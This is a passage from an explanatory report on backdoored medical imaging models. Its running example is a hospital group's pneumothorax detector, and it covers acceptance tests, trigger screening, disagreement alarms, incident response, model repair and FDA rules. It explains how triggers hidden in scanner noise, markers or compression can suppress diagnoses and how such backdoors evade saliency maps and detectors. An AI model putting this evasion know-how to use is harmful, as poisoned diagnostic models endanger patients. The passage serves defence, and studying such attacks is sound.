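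If a version accounts for 1% of the hospital group's studies, a random set of 100 positives will contain about one image from it. The group should instead search its archive for about ten positives from each version, which is feasible because a version that common produces about 25 positives a year. Ten is plenty to reveal a trigger that hides 98% of detections, because even a program as weak on one machine as the one in Switzerland would have only about a 1 in 45,000 chance of missing all ten.

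The more subgroups testers examine, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. With 20 subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. When a subgroup looks suspicious, testers should test new images from it before drawing conclusions.

### Adding and removing marks

Sorting results can expose only triggers already in the test images. To look for others, the group can alter the images and compare the model's answers before and after. Unlike trigger inversion, these challenge tests start with patterns that people have reason to suspect.

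The group could paste a side marker from one of its sites onto each of the 90 test images in which its model correctly detects a pneumothorax. If the model still detects all 90, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.3% on the failure rate for that marker. The group would then repeat the test with its other markers, burned-in text, and the logos and borders that its scanners add. It should place each mark in several positions, since a mark may trigger a backdoor in only one of them.

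Removing marks tests the opposite case, in which a trigger is already on the image. If a model detects a pneumothorax only after someone covers a corner label, the label deserves investigation. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* shows how much an ordinary model can depend on text. A network trained on unedited images to recognise frontal chest views became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text. Networks trained on images with the text removed did well whether the researchers covered the text with boxes or filled it in to match the surroundings.

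The group must avoid covering the disease as well. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made radiographs, includes masks 4 and 26 pixels wide around the edge of a 256-pixel image. The narrow mask hides about 6% of the image and the wide one about 37%. In a standing patient, the air of a pneumothorax usually collects at the top of the lung, so a wide mask could hide it and turn a correct positive into a reasonable negative.

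*RoentMod* (2026) describes a newer tool that edits a real chest radiograph to show a chosen finding instead of adding a mark. Radiologists judged the results realistic 93% of the time, and the tool added the requested finding correctly 89% to 99% of the time. Tests with these images showed that several chest X-ray models used unrelated diseases as shortcuts. The hospital group could use such a tool to check, for example, whether adding an enlarged heart makes its model stop reporting a pneumothorax. However, the editor is also a neural network, and its edits could leave faint traces that affect the model's answer.

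### Compression and resampling

Hospitals often compress or resize images, and an attacker could use the traces of that processing as the trigger. The group can test for this by processing positive images in the same ways. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* offers practical test conditions: JPEG compression at quality levels of 95, 85, 75 and 50, and shrinking a 256-pixel image to 192, 128 or 64 pixels before enlarging it again. *CRS-Bench* adds blur, noise, lower contrast and cropping, each at three strengths. It derives the random noise from a hash of the image's identifier, so every encoder receives the same altered image.

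Neither benchmark tests for backdoors, so the group would have to decide for itself what counts as a suspicious result. Ordinary damage should get worse as compression gets stronger. If detections dropped sharply at quality 95, where a radiologist would hardly see a difference, and recovered at the stronger compression of quality 75, the model might be responding to a particular trace of processing.

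The group should also look for results that change from negative to positive after compression, since compression may have destroyed a trigger in the original image. Fine patterns are more likely to be destroyed, because JPEG mainly discards fine detail. Feng and colleagues put their trigger in the coarse pattern of light and dark, which compression would probably leave largely intact.

### A reference model from another base network

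Any of these alterations can also mislead a model without a backdoor or tampered weights, as the yellow square did in Gu and colleagues' road-sign test. The group therefore needs to compare the candidate with a second model, fine-tuned for the same task from a different publisher's base network. If both models fail on one scanner's images, the images are probably difficult. If only the candidate fails, the group has reason to suspect the candidate's base network or training.

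Suppose that both models normally have a sensitivity of 90% and err independently, and that the candidate has the scanner backdoor. On the 90 test positives from other machines, each model would find about eight pneumothoraces that the other missed. On the ten from the affected scanner, the reference model would find about nine and the candidate none. If the models were equally good on that scanner, the chance that all nine disagreements would favor the same model is 2 × (½)⁹, or 0.4%. Because sound models also disagree often, whether the disagreements on one scanner consistently favor one model is more informative than the total number of disagreements.

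The group can also run both models on a past year's studies without relabelling them, and have radiologists read only the disagreements. With the scanner backdoor, the reference model would find about 220 pneumothoraces from one machine that the other model missed. With a trigger on 0.1% of studies, it would find about two that the other model missed, and these would be hard to pick out among as many as 450 ordinary disagreements over positive images.

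The comparison works only if the two models do not share the fault. If the group trained both on the same poisoned radiographs, both could learn the backdoor and give the same wrong answer. Ideally, different people would train them on images from different sources, but the group has only 20,000 training radiographs, and splitting them would probably make both models worse. A reasonable compromise is to train the candidate on all of them and the reference model on the half with the best-documented labels. The reference model would be less accurate, but the group would use it only for comparison.

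### Keeping some test images secret

A sequestered test set is a collection of labelled images that the model's developers never see. Without one, a contractor could train the model on the test images and report an excellent result. A group outside the development team should hold the set, run the model on an isolated machine and report only summary figures. The group should also keep its list of challenge marks secret, since an attacker who knew the list could choose a different trigger.

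The developers learn something about the hidden test images from every result they receive. If they submit 20 versions and keep the best, they have partly fitted the model to those images. The group running the tests should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace some images each year.

The set should also be recent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the cut-off. If the hospital group used only old images, it could miss a trigger tied to a scanner or software version installed since then.

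### What saliency maps show

The heat maps that Nwadike and colleagues recommended for spotting a trigger are also called saliency maps. Grad-CAM, a popular way to make them, takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly it affects the score for the chosen answer, and adds them together. It takes very little computing, and many developers already use it.

A heatmap of the image areas that influenced a model's prediction can work well for detecting a backdoor when the trigger is a visible patch. In *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, Coduri (2025) put a 4-by-4 white square on brain MRI scans. In the published examples, the highlighted area moved from the medically relevant region to the square. One of the two fully fine-tuned models lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy on clean scans, so it might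 have passed ordinary validation. The other lost 18 points, which would have been hard to overlook.

In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured how reliably seven explanation methods highlight the trigger, using backdoored models that classified COVID-19 radiographs. They divided the overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. For eight kinds of fixed patch, Grad-CAM scored between 0.04 and 0.32. Guided backpropagation, which traces influence back to individual pixels, scored between 0.21 and 0.86.

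A low score can mean that the map highlighted too large an area, so Sun and colleagues also replaced the highlighted pixels with those from the original image. With Grad-CAM, this restored the original answer 13% to 68% of the time, depending on the patch. A radiologist who relied on Grad-CAM could therefore miss even a visible trigger.

Grad-CAM's results on image-wide triggers are mixed. On skin photographs, it missed the trigger that Feng and colleagues designed but exposed a blended trigger and one that slightly warped the image. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports another subtle trigger, tested on everyday photographs, whose maps were indistinguishable from a clean model's. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, considers blended and invisible triggers substantially harder to detect than local patches. A normal-looking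 map is therefore poor evidence that an image has no trigger.

A more basic problem for acceptance testing is that the hospital group may have no triggered images to examine, whereas the researchers had them in all of these experiments. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with hand and knee radiographs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then compared the models' saliency maps with those of normal models on images without the planted signal. None of the four methods they tested, which included guided backpropagation but not Grad-CAM, reliably revealed the dependence. Some maps also suggested that a normal model relied on a signal it did not use.

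Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible false signals did not detect the problem using any of the explanation methods, including a saliency map. The saliency map was ineffective even for participants who had been warned. The task was not medical, but the participants were in much the same position as a hospital team approving a model.

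An attacker can also tamper with the explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes attacks that change a model's answer but leave the saliency map unchanged.

Saliency maps are still useful for choosing what to test next. For the ten pneumothoraces that its model missed, the hospital group should map the areas that supported the answer "no pneumothorax", because a map for "pneumothorax" could leave out the feature that suppressed the finding. If several maps highlight the same label or corner, the group can copy that area onto radiographs that the model reads correctly and see whether the answers change. SentiNet, a 2018 defence, automates a similar procedure. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, SentiNet assumes a small trigger with recognisable edges, because it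 has to cut the pattern out before pasting it elsewhere.

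## Watching a deployed model and acting on a suspected backdoor

The hospital group's acceptance tests covered only the images and marks that its testers thought to try. In use, the model processes 50,000 studies a year, and some may carry a trigger that nobody imagined. The group can screen each incoming image for triggers or watch the model's answers for suspicious clusters of errors. Watching the answers is probably more useful for a model that detects only pneumothorax.

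### Screening incoming images

Most triggers work on almost any image, and an early screening method uses this to detect them. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with others picked at random and checks whether the network's prediction changes. When a clean handwritten 8 was mixed with a 5, 3, 0 or 7, the predictions varied. When the 8 carried the trigger, the network classified every blend as a 7. STRIP measures the variety of the predictions as entropy, which is close to zero if the network keeps making the same confident prediction, and flags the image if the entropy is too low. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones in tests on digits, road signs and everyday photographs.

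STRIP would work badly for the hospital group. About 95% of the group's radiographs show no pneumothorax, so the model would nearly always output "no pneumothorax" for a clean normal radiograph blended with others, just as it would for a triggered one. The group could instead blend each image only with radiographs known to show a pneumothorax and check whether the model ever outputs "pneumothorax", but it would have to test that variant itself.

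Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, took a different approach. They trained a second network, called a decoder, to redraw an image from the encoder's features and a few visible fragments of the original. If a trigger gives a photograph of a cat the features of an aeroplane, the decoder draws something unlike a cat. The score is the squared difference between the two images:

error(x) = ‖x − decoder(f(x), visible fragments of x)‖²

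Here f(x) is the encoder's list of features. The decoder receives about 10% of each image during training but only about 1% during screening, which forces it to rely on the features. DeDe raises an alarm if the error is more than 1.5 times the average in training.

Across five attacks, Hou and colleagues report that DeDe caught 85% to 100% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 0% to 15% of clean ones. For each attack, the share of triggered images it missed almost exactly equals the share of clean images it flagged. This suggests that the threshold behind these figures was chosen using images already known to be triggered, which a hospital could not do.

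DeDe did much worse when Jin and colleagues tried it on Poison-then-Hide, the backdoor that appears after fine-tuning. It rejected 79% of clean aerial photographs with ResNet-50 and 89% with CLIP. The attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 87% to 18% because DeDe rejected most images, with or without the trigger. The trigger still worked on 96% of the triggered images that DeDe let through.

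Radiographs would probably be harder still, because their classes can look much more alike than a cat and an aeroplane do. A chest with a small pneumothorax differs from a normal one by little more than a thin line, so even if the trigger changed the features completely from "pneumothorax" to "normal", the redrawn image might hardly differ from the original.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works without a decoder. It divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order, recording the encoder's features as it goes. It stops after three quarters of the squares, because by then even a clean image has lost too much information. A clean image's features change gradually, while those of an image with a trigger barely change until enough of the trigger is covered, and then change sharply.

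To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS groups the feature lists by distance. It sets the grouping distance from the first five:

radius = s × (average distance between the first five feature lists)

The constant s is 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones. If the lists form more than one group, the method flags the image. The method needs no training and no other images.

Huang and colleagues compared it with DeDe and with PatchProcessing, which is related to STRIP and removes and shuffles pieces of the image. Each cell gives the share of triggered images caught, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

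| Attack and network | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84% / 23% | 89% / 19% | 96% / 17% |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 75% / 25% | 70% / 21% | 83% / 19% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 63% / 32% | 70% / 25% | 93% / 28% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 83% / 27% | 55% / 28% | 96% / 26% |
| BadVision, image-captioning model | 41% / 28% | 7% / 30% | 97% / 24% |

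BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered images in every test. Its detection rate for Drupe was low, but about half of the triggered images it missed did not set off the backdoor. The problem is the number of false alarms, which at these rates would be 8,700 to 14,200 a year for the hospital group, or 24 to 39 a day. If 50 studies a year carried a trigger, fewer than 1 alarm in 170 would be genuine.

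The group could lower the false-alarm rate by adjusting the settings on its own clean images. Huang and colleagues report rates near zero with some settings, while detecting more triggered images than the other methods. But without triggered radiographs, the group could not measure how many triggered images the new settings missed. All of these tests used non-medical images.

Speed is less of an obstacle. On one graphics card, BackdoorIDS took about 0.2 seconds per image with CLIP networks and 3.2 seconds with the captioning model. The group could therefore keep it for investigations, where a high false-alarm rate matters less. Suppose the model has missed 15 pneumothoraces from one scanner in a month. BackdoorIDS should flag three or four of them if the misses were ordinary errors, and 12 or more if a trigger caused them.

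A hospital could also alter every image slightly to try to destroy the trigger. Khan and colleagues tried this on medical models with poisoned prompts. After heavy JPEG compression, the models still assigned between 45% and 88% of triggered images to the target class, and their accuracy on clean images fell by as much as 15 percentage points. Blurring reduced accuracy less but was usually less effective against the backdoor.

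### Alarms from disagreement

The easiest alarm to run compares the model's answer with the radiologist's final report. Suppose a backdoor hides every pneumothorax when triggered by the characteristic noise of one scanner, which takes 10% of the studies. That scanner images about 21 pneumothoraces a month. The model would normally miss two of them, but with the backdoor it misses all 21. If radiologists who see the model's "no pneumothorax" overlook 21% to 33% of the cases, as in Bernstein and colleagues' small experiment, they still report 14 to 17. The monthly count of reported pneumothoraces that the model called negative would therefore rise from about two to at least 14, which should be obvious to anyone who keeps the count by scanner.

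This alarm cannot reveal the four to seven cases a month that the radiologist also missed. To detect those, the group can keep running the reference model from its acceptance tests without showing anyone its answers. If both models have 90% sensitivity, err independently and wrongly flag 5% of normal radiographs, the number of radiographs from that scanner that only the reference model flags would rise from about 21 a month to about 39. Chance would rarely produce such a jump, since the count normally varies by only about five either way. Reviewing every disagreement would be tedious, because the reference model would raise more than 2,000 false alarms a year across all scanners. The group should track the rate of disagreement for each scanner and review individual cases only when that rate changes.

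Abtahi and colleagues propose a more ambitious version using MEDLEY, a framework that runs several different models on each case and shows clinicians where the models disagree instead of averaging their answers. A hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for three warning signs: more disagreement in one group of patients, a cluster of disagreements in time that ordinary drift would not explain, and disagreement concentrated on one kind of decision. For a pneumonia model like the one in their scenario A1, they suggest comparing the current version with the two before it and with other vendors' models.

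The idea is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it detects poisoned imaging models. Abtahi and colleagues call all of their configurations unvalidated, and list the number of alerts, the amount of computing required and the false-alarm rate as open questions. The original demonstration, *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025), gave synthetic written cases to language models. The models produced an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per case, and as many as 59 for one case. This shows that software can collect and organise disagreement between models, but recognising an attack in that disagreement is much harder.

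The choice of models matters more than their number. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share a weakness. Versions of one product usually aren't that different. If the vendor built them all on the same base network, comparing them could expose a fault introduced by the latest update, but a backdoor in the base network could affect every version. Products from competing vendors can have the same problem if they started from the same public encoder. A hospital should therefore ask each vendor which base network it used, and count models that share one as one model.

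If both models have the same backdoor, it might still be detectable because they agree too often. In the scanner example, the two models would normally disagree on about 41 radiographs a month from that machine. If both had the backdoor and always output "no pneumothorax", they would disagree on none. An alarm triggered only by rising disagreement would miss this, so the group should also investigate a sudden fall. The radiologists' reports would also expose the fault, since radiologists do not depend on the base network.

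None of these alarms would detect a trigger that appears in only 0.1% of studies, because it would cause two or three extra misses a year, too few to stand out.

### Telling tampering from drift and scanner faults

A fall in a model's sensitivity on one scanner could mean that the scanner's detector is failing, a software update has changed its images, the patients have changed, or someone has tampered with the model. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if different vendors' models agree with each other but not with older versions, the change is probably legitimate, and that if one vendor's model disagrees with the rest, someone may have targeted it. This comparison is a reasonable place to start, but an untampered model can also do badly on one make of scanner, as Blum and colleagues found when they tested a mammography program.

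A useful first test is to rerun last year's images and compare the results with the logged scores. If the scores match, the model has probably not changed and the group should look at the new images. If many scores differ, even slightly, the weights or the software has changed.

| Explanation | Old images, rerun now | New images | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients or practice | Same scores | Gradual change, in several models | Referrals, diagnosis rates, patient ages |
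| Scanner fault or update | Same scores | Sudden change on one machine, often in several models | Service log, software version in the DICOM file |
| Altered weights or software | Many scores differ slightly | Change begins on the day of an update or login | Model hash, update log, administrator logins |
| Images edited on the network | Same scores | Change in the edited images only | Image hashes from the scanner, archive and model server |
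| Backdoor present from the start | Same scores | Change begins when the trigger first appears, in this model only | Scanner updates, new markers, results of the reference model |

The hardest case is a backdoor whose trigger arrives with a scanner update. The service log would show the update, and the group might accept that as the explanation and stop investigating. It should also copy the new marker or processing style onto pneumothorax-positive images from other scanners and check whether the model stops detecting the pneumothoraces.

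The model's scores can also help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary error. Huang and colleagues observe that a backdoored network typically gives a triggered image a probability near 100% for the target class, while its probabilities for clean images are more spread out. In an ordinary miss, the score often falls just below the cut-off. A miss is more suspicious if the model is almost certain that a large, obvious pneumothorax is absent, although shortcut learning can also cause confident errors.

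All of this depends on keeping the right records. For every study, the log should hold the time, the scanner and its software version, a hash of the image as the model received it, the hash of the model file, the exact score and the result that the radiologist saw. The group cannot compare scores if the log holds only "positive" or "negative". At a kilobyte per study, a year of records is about 50 megabytes. The group should send each record to a separate system as it is written, so that someone who breaks into the model server cannot edit it.

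### The first hours after an alarm

Abtahi and colleagues include incident response among the policy and governance measures in their defence, but give no procedure for it. Taking the steps below in order protects patients first and preserves the evidence.

1. **Bypass the model.** The router should stop sending it images, and the archive should hide its negative results for studies that no radiologist has read. Staff should leave the server running, because switching it off would erase any altered weights or code in its memory.
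2. **Preserve the files and logs.** The group should copy the model file, the weights in the graphics card's memory, the software that prepares the images, and the logs from the server and router. It should also copy the affected images from each system that still holds them, hash every copy, and ask the vendor not to install updates in the meantime.
3. **Compare the model with the recorded hash.** The installed file should match e85c, the last hash in the custody record.
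4. **Warn the clinicians.** The message should name the finding, scanners and dates involved, and say that earlier negative results may be wrong. It need not claim that an attack has happened.
5. **Re-read the affected studies,** starting with patients who are still in hospital.
6. **Report the problem** to the vendor, the publisher of the base network and the authorities that the law requires.

The radiologist on duty should have the authority to bypass the model as a first step, without asking the vendor. The model normally flags about six pneumothoraces a day, and during a bypass those patients would go back to the ordinary queue. But a person would still read every radiograph, so bypassing the model for a day over a false alarm seems acceptable.

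If the installed file does not match e85c, someone replaced it after the last entry in the record. If the file matches but the copy from memory does not, the fault is on the server. A match in both places means nobody has changed the weights since the group installed them, but a backdoor could have been planted earlier.

### The look-back

Suppose the evidence points to one scanner over the past six months. That scanner produces 10% of the group's 50,000 yearly studies, or 5,000, so the group has 2,500 from those six months to re-read. About 125 of them should show a pneumothorax. If the backdoor made the model miss all 125, and radiologists overlooked 21% to 33% of them as in the experiment above, the group would be looking for 26 to 41 missed cases, compared with about three if the radiologists had worked without AI.

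At two minutes per radiograph, the job takes about 83 hours. The reference model can put the most urgent cases first. It would flag roughly 150 studies whose reports don't already mention a pneumothorax, and a radiologist could read those in five hours. In theory they would include 90% of the missed cases, but the share would probably be lower in practice, because a pneumothorax that a radiologist overlooked is likely to be small and hard for any model to detect. The group should therefore read the rest as well.

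The readers should not see the original report or the model's answer, which could mislead them in the same way as before. Mixing in some known pneumothoraces would keep them alert and show how many they miss. When they find a new case, someone needs to check what happened to the patient. After six months, many small pneumothoraces will have healed, but a missed lung cancer could still need treatment, so a look-back for a cancer model would be more urgent.

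The six-month look-back period needs a justification. If somebody replaced the model file, the look-back should start from the last time the server verifiably loaded the right one. If the file never changed, it should start from the day the trigger first appeared on the images, or from the day of installation if nobody can establish that. If the look-back cannot be narrowed to one scanner, it covers 25,000 studies, which would take more than 800 hours to read. The group would then have to begin with the radiographs that the reference model flags and decide from the results how much further to go.

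### Repairing the model

Several methods are designed to remove a backdoor without replacing the network. Jin and colleagues tested four of them on Poison-then-Hide, using aerial photographs. They then trained the resulting networks further on clean images, as a hospital would when updating its model. Three of the methods either failed immediately or became less effective during that training.

Fine-pruning switches off the channels that respond least to clean images, on the theory that a backdoor occupies parts of the network that contribute little to ordinary predictions. MIMIC trains the suspect network to imitate a clean one, giving the most weight to the layers that share the most information with the final features. MARTINI reconstructs likely triggers, adds them to images, and retrains the network on those images with the correct labels. CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues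 designed mainly to scan for backdoors, can retrain the network in the same way with the pattern it recovers.

| Repair | Attack success before | Straight after repair | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, ResNet-50 | 87% | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference network, ResNet-50 | 87% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference network, ResNet-50 | 87% | 2.9% | 25% |
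| MARTINI, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 81.5% |
| CLIP-Inspector, CLIP | 60% | 2.2% | not reported |

Fine-pruning cut accuracy from 93% to 62%, and the training that restored the accuracy also brought back much of the backdoor. Pruning the downloaded model before fine-tuning it was no better, as the backdoor's final success rate was 60%.

Among the repair methods tested on ResNet-50, MIMIC did best when it had a clean network to imitate. But a hospital with a clean network could fine-tune it and discard the suspect model.

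MARTINI lowered accuracy from 92% to 62% without weakening the backdoor at all. The test may not exactly match a victim's situation. Jin and colleagues say they applied MARTINI to a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures match those they give elsewhere for the network before the attacker hid the backdoor. Either way, the result gives little reason to rely on MARTINI.

CLIP-Inspector is the exception. Its repair left accuracy at 95% and the attack success rate at 2.2%, which is about what a useless trigger would score on a task with 45 classes. In their own tests on models with trained prompts, Jindal and colleagues brought the success rate below 10% within a couple of fine-tuning steps and kept accuracy within one percentage point. The method works only on CLIP-type models, and the repair may not be permanent, since it has not been tested after further training. The scan cannot determine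 whether a two-class model has a backdoor, but a team could still recover a pattern for each class and use both in the repair.

Prompts have a repair of their own, and the evidence for it comes from medical images. DePLe, from Khan and colleagues, trains a new prompt on clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. It minimises

loss = (error on clean images) − (average squared distance between the two prompts' text features)

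The encoders remain frozen. In the best case, MedCLIP on COVID-19 radiographs, the attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1%. For the same model on mixed chest radiographs, it fell from 99.1% to 19.2%. BioMedCLIP on COVID-19 radiographs still gave the target class on 54.4% of triggered images, and the success rate for QuiltNet on digestive tissue fell only from 82.0% to 66.4%. In four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trigger still worked more than half the time.

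Accuracy on clean images usually stayed about the same or rose, by up to seven percentage points, though it fell by six points for BioMedCLIP on pneumonia radiographs. Khan and colleagues found that the gains disappeared when they trained the new prompt without reference to the suspect one. They do not report the attack's success rate for that version, which is the comparison a hospital most needs. DePLe requires the same kind of clean labelled images as training a prompt from scratch, so discarding the suspect prompt and training a new one may be just as safe. Some of the attack's remaining success could also come from a trigger that misleads the frozen encoder whatever the prompt, and a new prompt would not fix that.

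### Replacing the model

If the only fault is a swapped file on the server, the group should first find out how the intruder got in, and can then rebuild the server and reinstall the recorded file. In most other cases, retraining is safer than repair, because the group probably does not know the exact trigger and so cannot test whether a repair has worked. Retraining is also practical, because the group already has the labelled radiographs and a repaired model would need the same revalidation as a new one.

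The new model has to leave out whatever caused the fault. If the group suspects the base network, it should start again from a different publisher's network, because earlier versions of its own model contain the same encoder. If it suspects the training images, changing the base network won't help, because the new model would learn the backdoor from the same images. The group can distinguish the two by fine-tuning a trial model from another base network on the same 20,000 radiographs, then testing it on the pneumothoraces that the old model missed. If the trial model also misses them, the training images are the more likely source. If it finds them, the group should suspect the old base network or whoever did the fine-tuning.

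The new model needs a new custody record, new scans, a cut-off chosen on its own scores, and the full set of acceptance tests on images it has not seen in training. Reusing the old validation results would be a mistake, even if the new model has the same design and training data.

The look-back also gives the group a set of real images on which the old model failed, which it didn't have the first time. The group should keep the 125 pneumothoraces from the affected scanner out of the new training set and use them as a test. A sound model with 90% sensitivity should find about 112. That result would put its true sensitivity on the scanner between about 83% and 94%, high enough to rule out a backdoor that hides nearly every case there.

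The new model should run on live studies, with its answers hidden from radiologists, until it has processed at least 100 cases of pneumothorax. That takes about two weeks at the group's usual volume. The old model and its logs should stay on an isolated machine until the investigation ends.

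## Meeting the rules and guidance for diagnostic models

A vendor or hospital could follow every rule for diagnostic software and still put a backdoored model into use. Several US and European texts now list poisoned training data or tampered base networks as risks, but none of them requires a model to pass a test showing it has no backdoor. Much of the detail is in guidance or voluntary standards, which a manufacturer can depart from if it meets the law another way.

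### Section 524B and the duty to keep a device secure

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as finding disease on a radiograph. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

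The main binding rule on the security of diagnostic models is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA considers even a device with a USB port able to connect. A commercial pneumothorax model that receives images over a hospital network would qualify.

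To get such a device authorised, the manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale and a software bill of materials. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as its update servers, are secure. It must release patches for ordinary flaws on a regular schedule and for critical ones as soon as possible.

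Section 524B does not mention weights or training data. Still, a backdoor that lets an outsider suppress a diagnosis looks like a critical flaw in any ordinary sense, so a vendor that discovered one would probably have to patch it. The patch would usually be a retrained model, which takes longer to make and validate than a normal software fix.

These duties apply only when a manufacturer makes a premarket submission, and some radiology software nearly stopped needing one. The company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. RSNA pointed out that the exemption would also have covered new products, including ones with novel architectures or data sources. Without a 510(k), section 524B would not have applied to an exempt product, so its manufacturer would not have had to show the FDA a security plan or bill of materials.

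On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also argued that having one device cleared does not prove a manufacturer is competent to develop the next.

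### The FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The FDA explains how to meet section 524B in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a final guidance issued on 3 February. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the guidance as a minor update to match new quality rules and notes that it mandates no specific technical measures. The quality rules themselves are binding and require manufacturers to validate their software and manage its risks.

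Several of the recommendations would make a model harder to tamper with. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. Under that assumption, a manufacturer would have to consider someone adding a trigger to a radiograph on its way to the model. The FDA also wants devices to reject updates without a valid signature, check that software is authentic before running it, and block unauthorised rollbacks to older versions. If the vendor signs the weight file along with the code, these measures should stop an intruder from swapping the file on the server.

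The FDA also recommends judging a security risk by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss the risk of a backdoor just because nobody has recorded a case in a clinical imaging product. The FDA also asks how the device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, which is the main danger from a tampered base network.

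None of this would reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the vendor signed it. The advice on bills of materials covers the manufacturer's own, purchased and open-source software, but does not make clear whether a downloaded weight file counts as a component. A vendor could therefore list its image-processing library and leave out the base network.

For fine-tuned models, the rules are weakest in how they treat changes. The FDA counts an algorithm change as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. Fine-tuning fits that description because it replaces only the weights. If the retrained model needs a new submission, the manufacturer can refer to its earlier security plan, state whether any critical flaws remain and supply a bill of materials, instead of providing the full security documentation.

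That may be reasonable for a conventional program, but it is hard to defend for a neural network, whose weights determine the diagnosis and can contain a backdoor. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but that does not cover undiscovered tampering in a base network.

### The draft that names data poisoning

The FDA addresses machine learning more directly in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). The draft lists data poisoning as a threat to medical diagnosis. It also mentions backdoors under model bias, and warns that attackers could exploit biases in pre-trained models by fine-tuning those models on skewed data.

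The draft is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a top priority for the FDA in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Until the FDA finishes it, the draft carries less weight than the February guidance, although both are advisory.

The draft recommends at least two kinds of security test, and neither is likely to find a backdoor in the weights. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, but a radiograph with a trigger is a well-formed file. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system. They might usefully show that an intruder could replace the weights, but they would not normally check whether the existing weights are sound.

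The draft suggests protecting against poisoning by checking the source of the data, looking for anomalies and comparing cryptographic hashes. The hospital group already does this for its 20,000 training radiographs. The draft also suggests adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered images so that it resists them. This is mainly a defence against evasion. It might weaken a backdoor if the altered images resembled the trigger, but a manufacturer could not rely on that.

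The draft's advice on ordinary validation may be more useful for finding backdoors than its security tests. The FDA asks for results by clinical site and imaging equipment, with a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup. A manufacturer that did this would have a good chance of finding a backdoor triggered by one make of scanner, if the test set included that make.

### AAMI CR515 and the pressure behind voluntary standards

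The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) has published CR515, a report on the security of machine-learning devices. It covers threats from data collection through maintenance, according to AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* counts 15 types of threat in the report, including compromised third-party components and backdoors planted through training data or model parameters.

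The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards in February 2026. Manufacturers can therefore cite the report in a submission, but they don't have to follow it. The compliance adviser Eric Henry, quoted by Arnett in the trade magazine 24×7, says he has seen the FDA paste text from optional standards into deficiency letters about submissions. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning. Both sources sell regulatory advice, but their accounts suggest that manufacturers would be unwise to ignore CR515.

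AAMI publishes reports like CR515 faster than full standards and with less review. Henry criticises CR515 for not explaining how its points fit into the design controls that manufacturers already use. Two manufacturers could both say they had considered CR515 after doing very different amounts of work. Henry suggests that hospitals ask a vendor which threats it modelled, what it assumed about the input data, and what happens if the model's behaviour changes after an update.

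### Updates that the FDA has approved in advance

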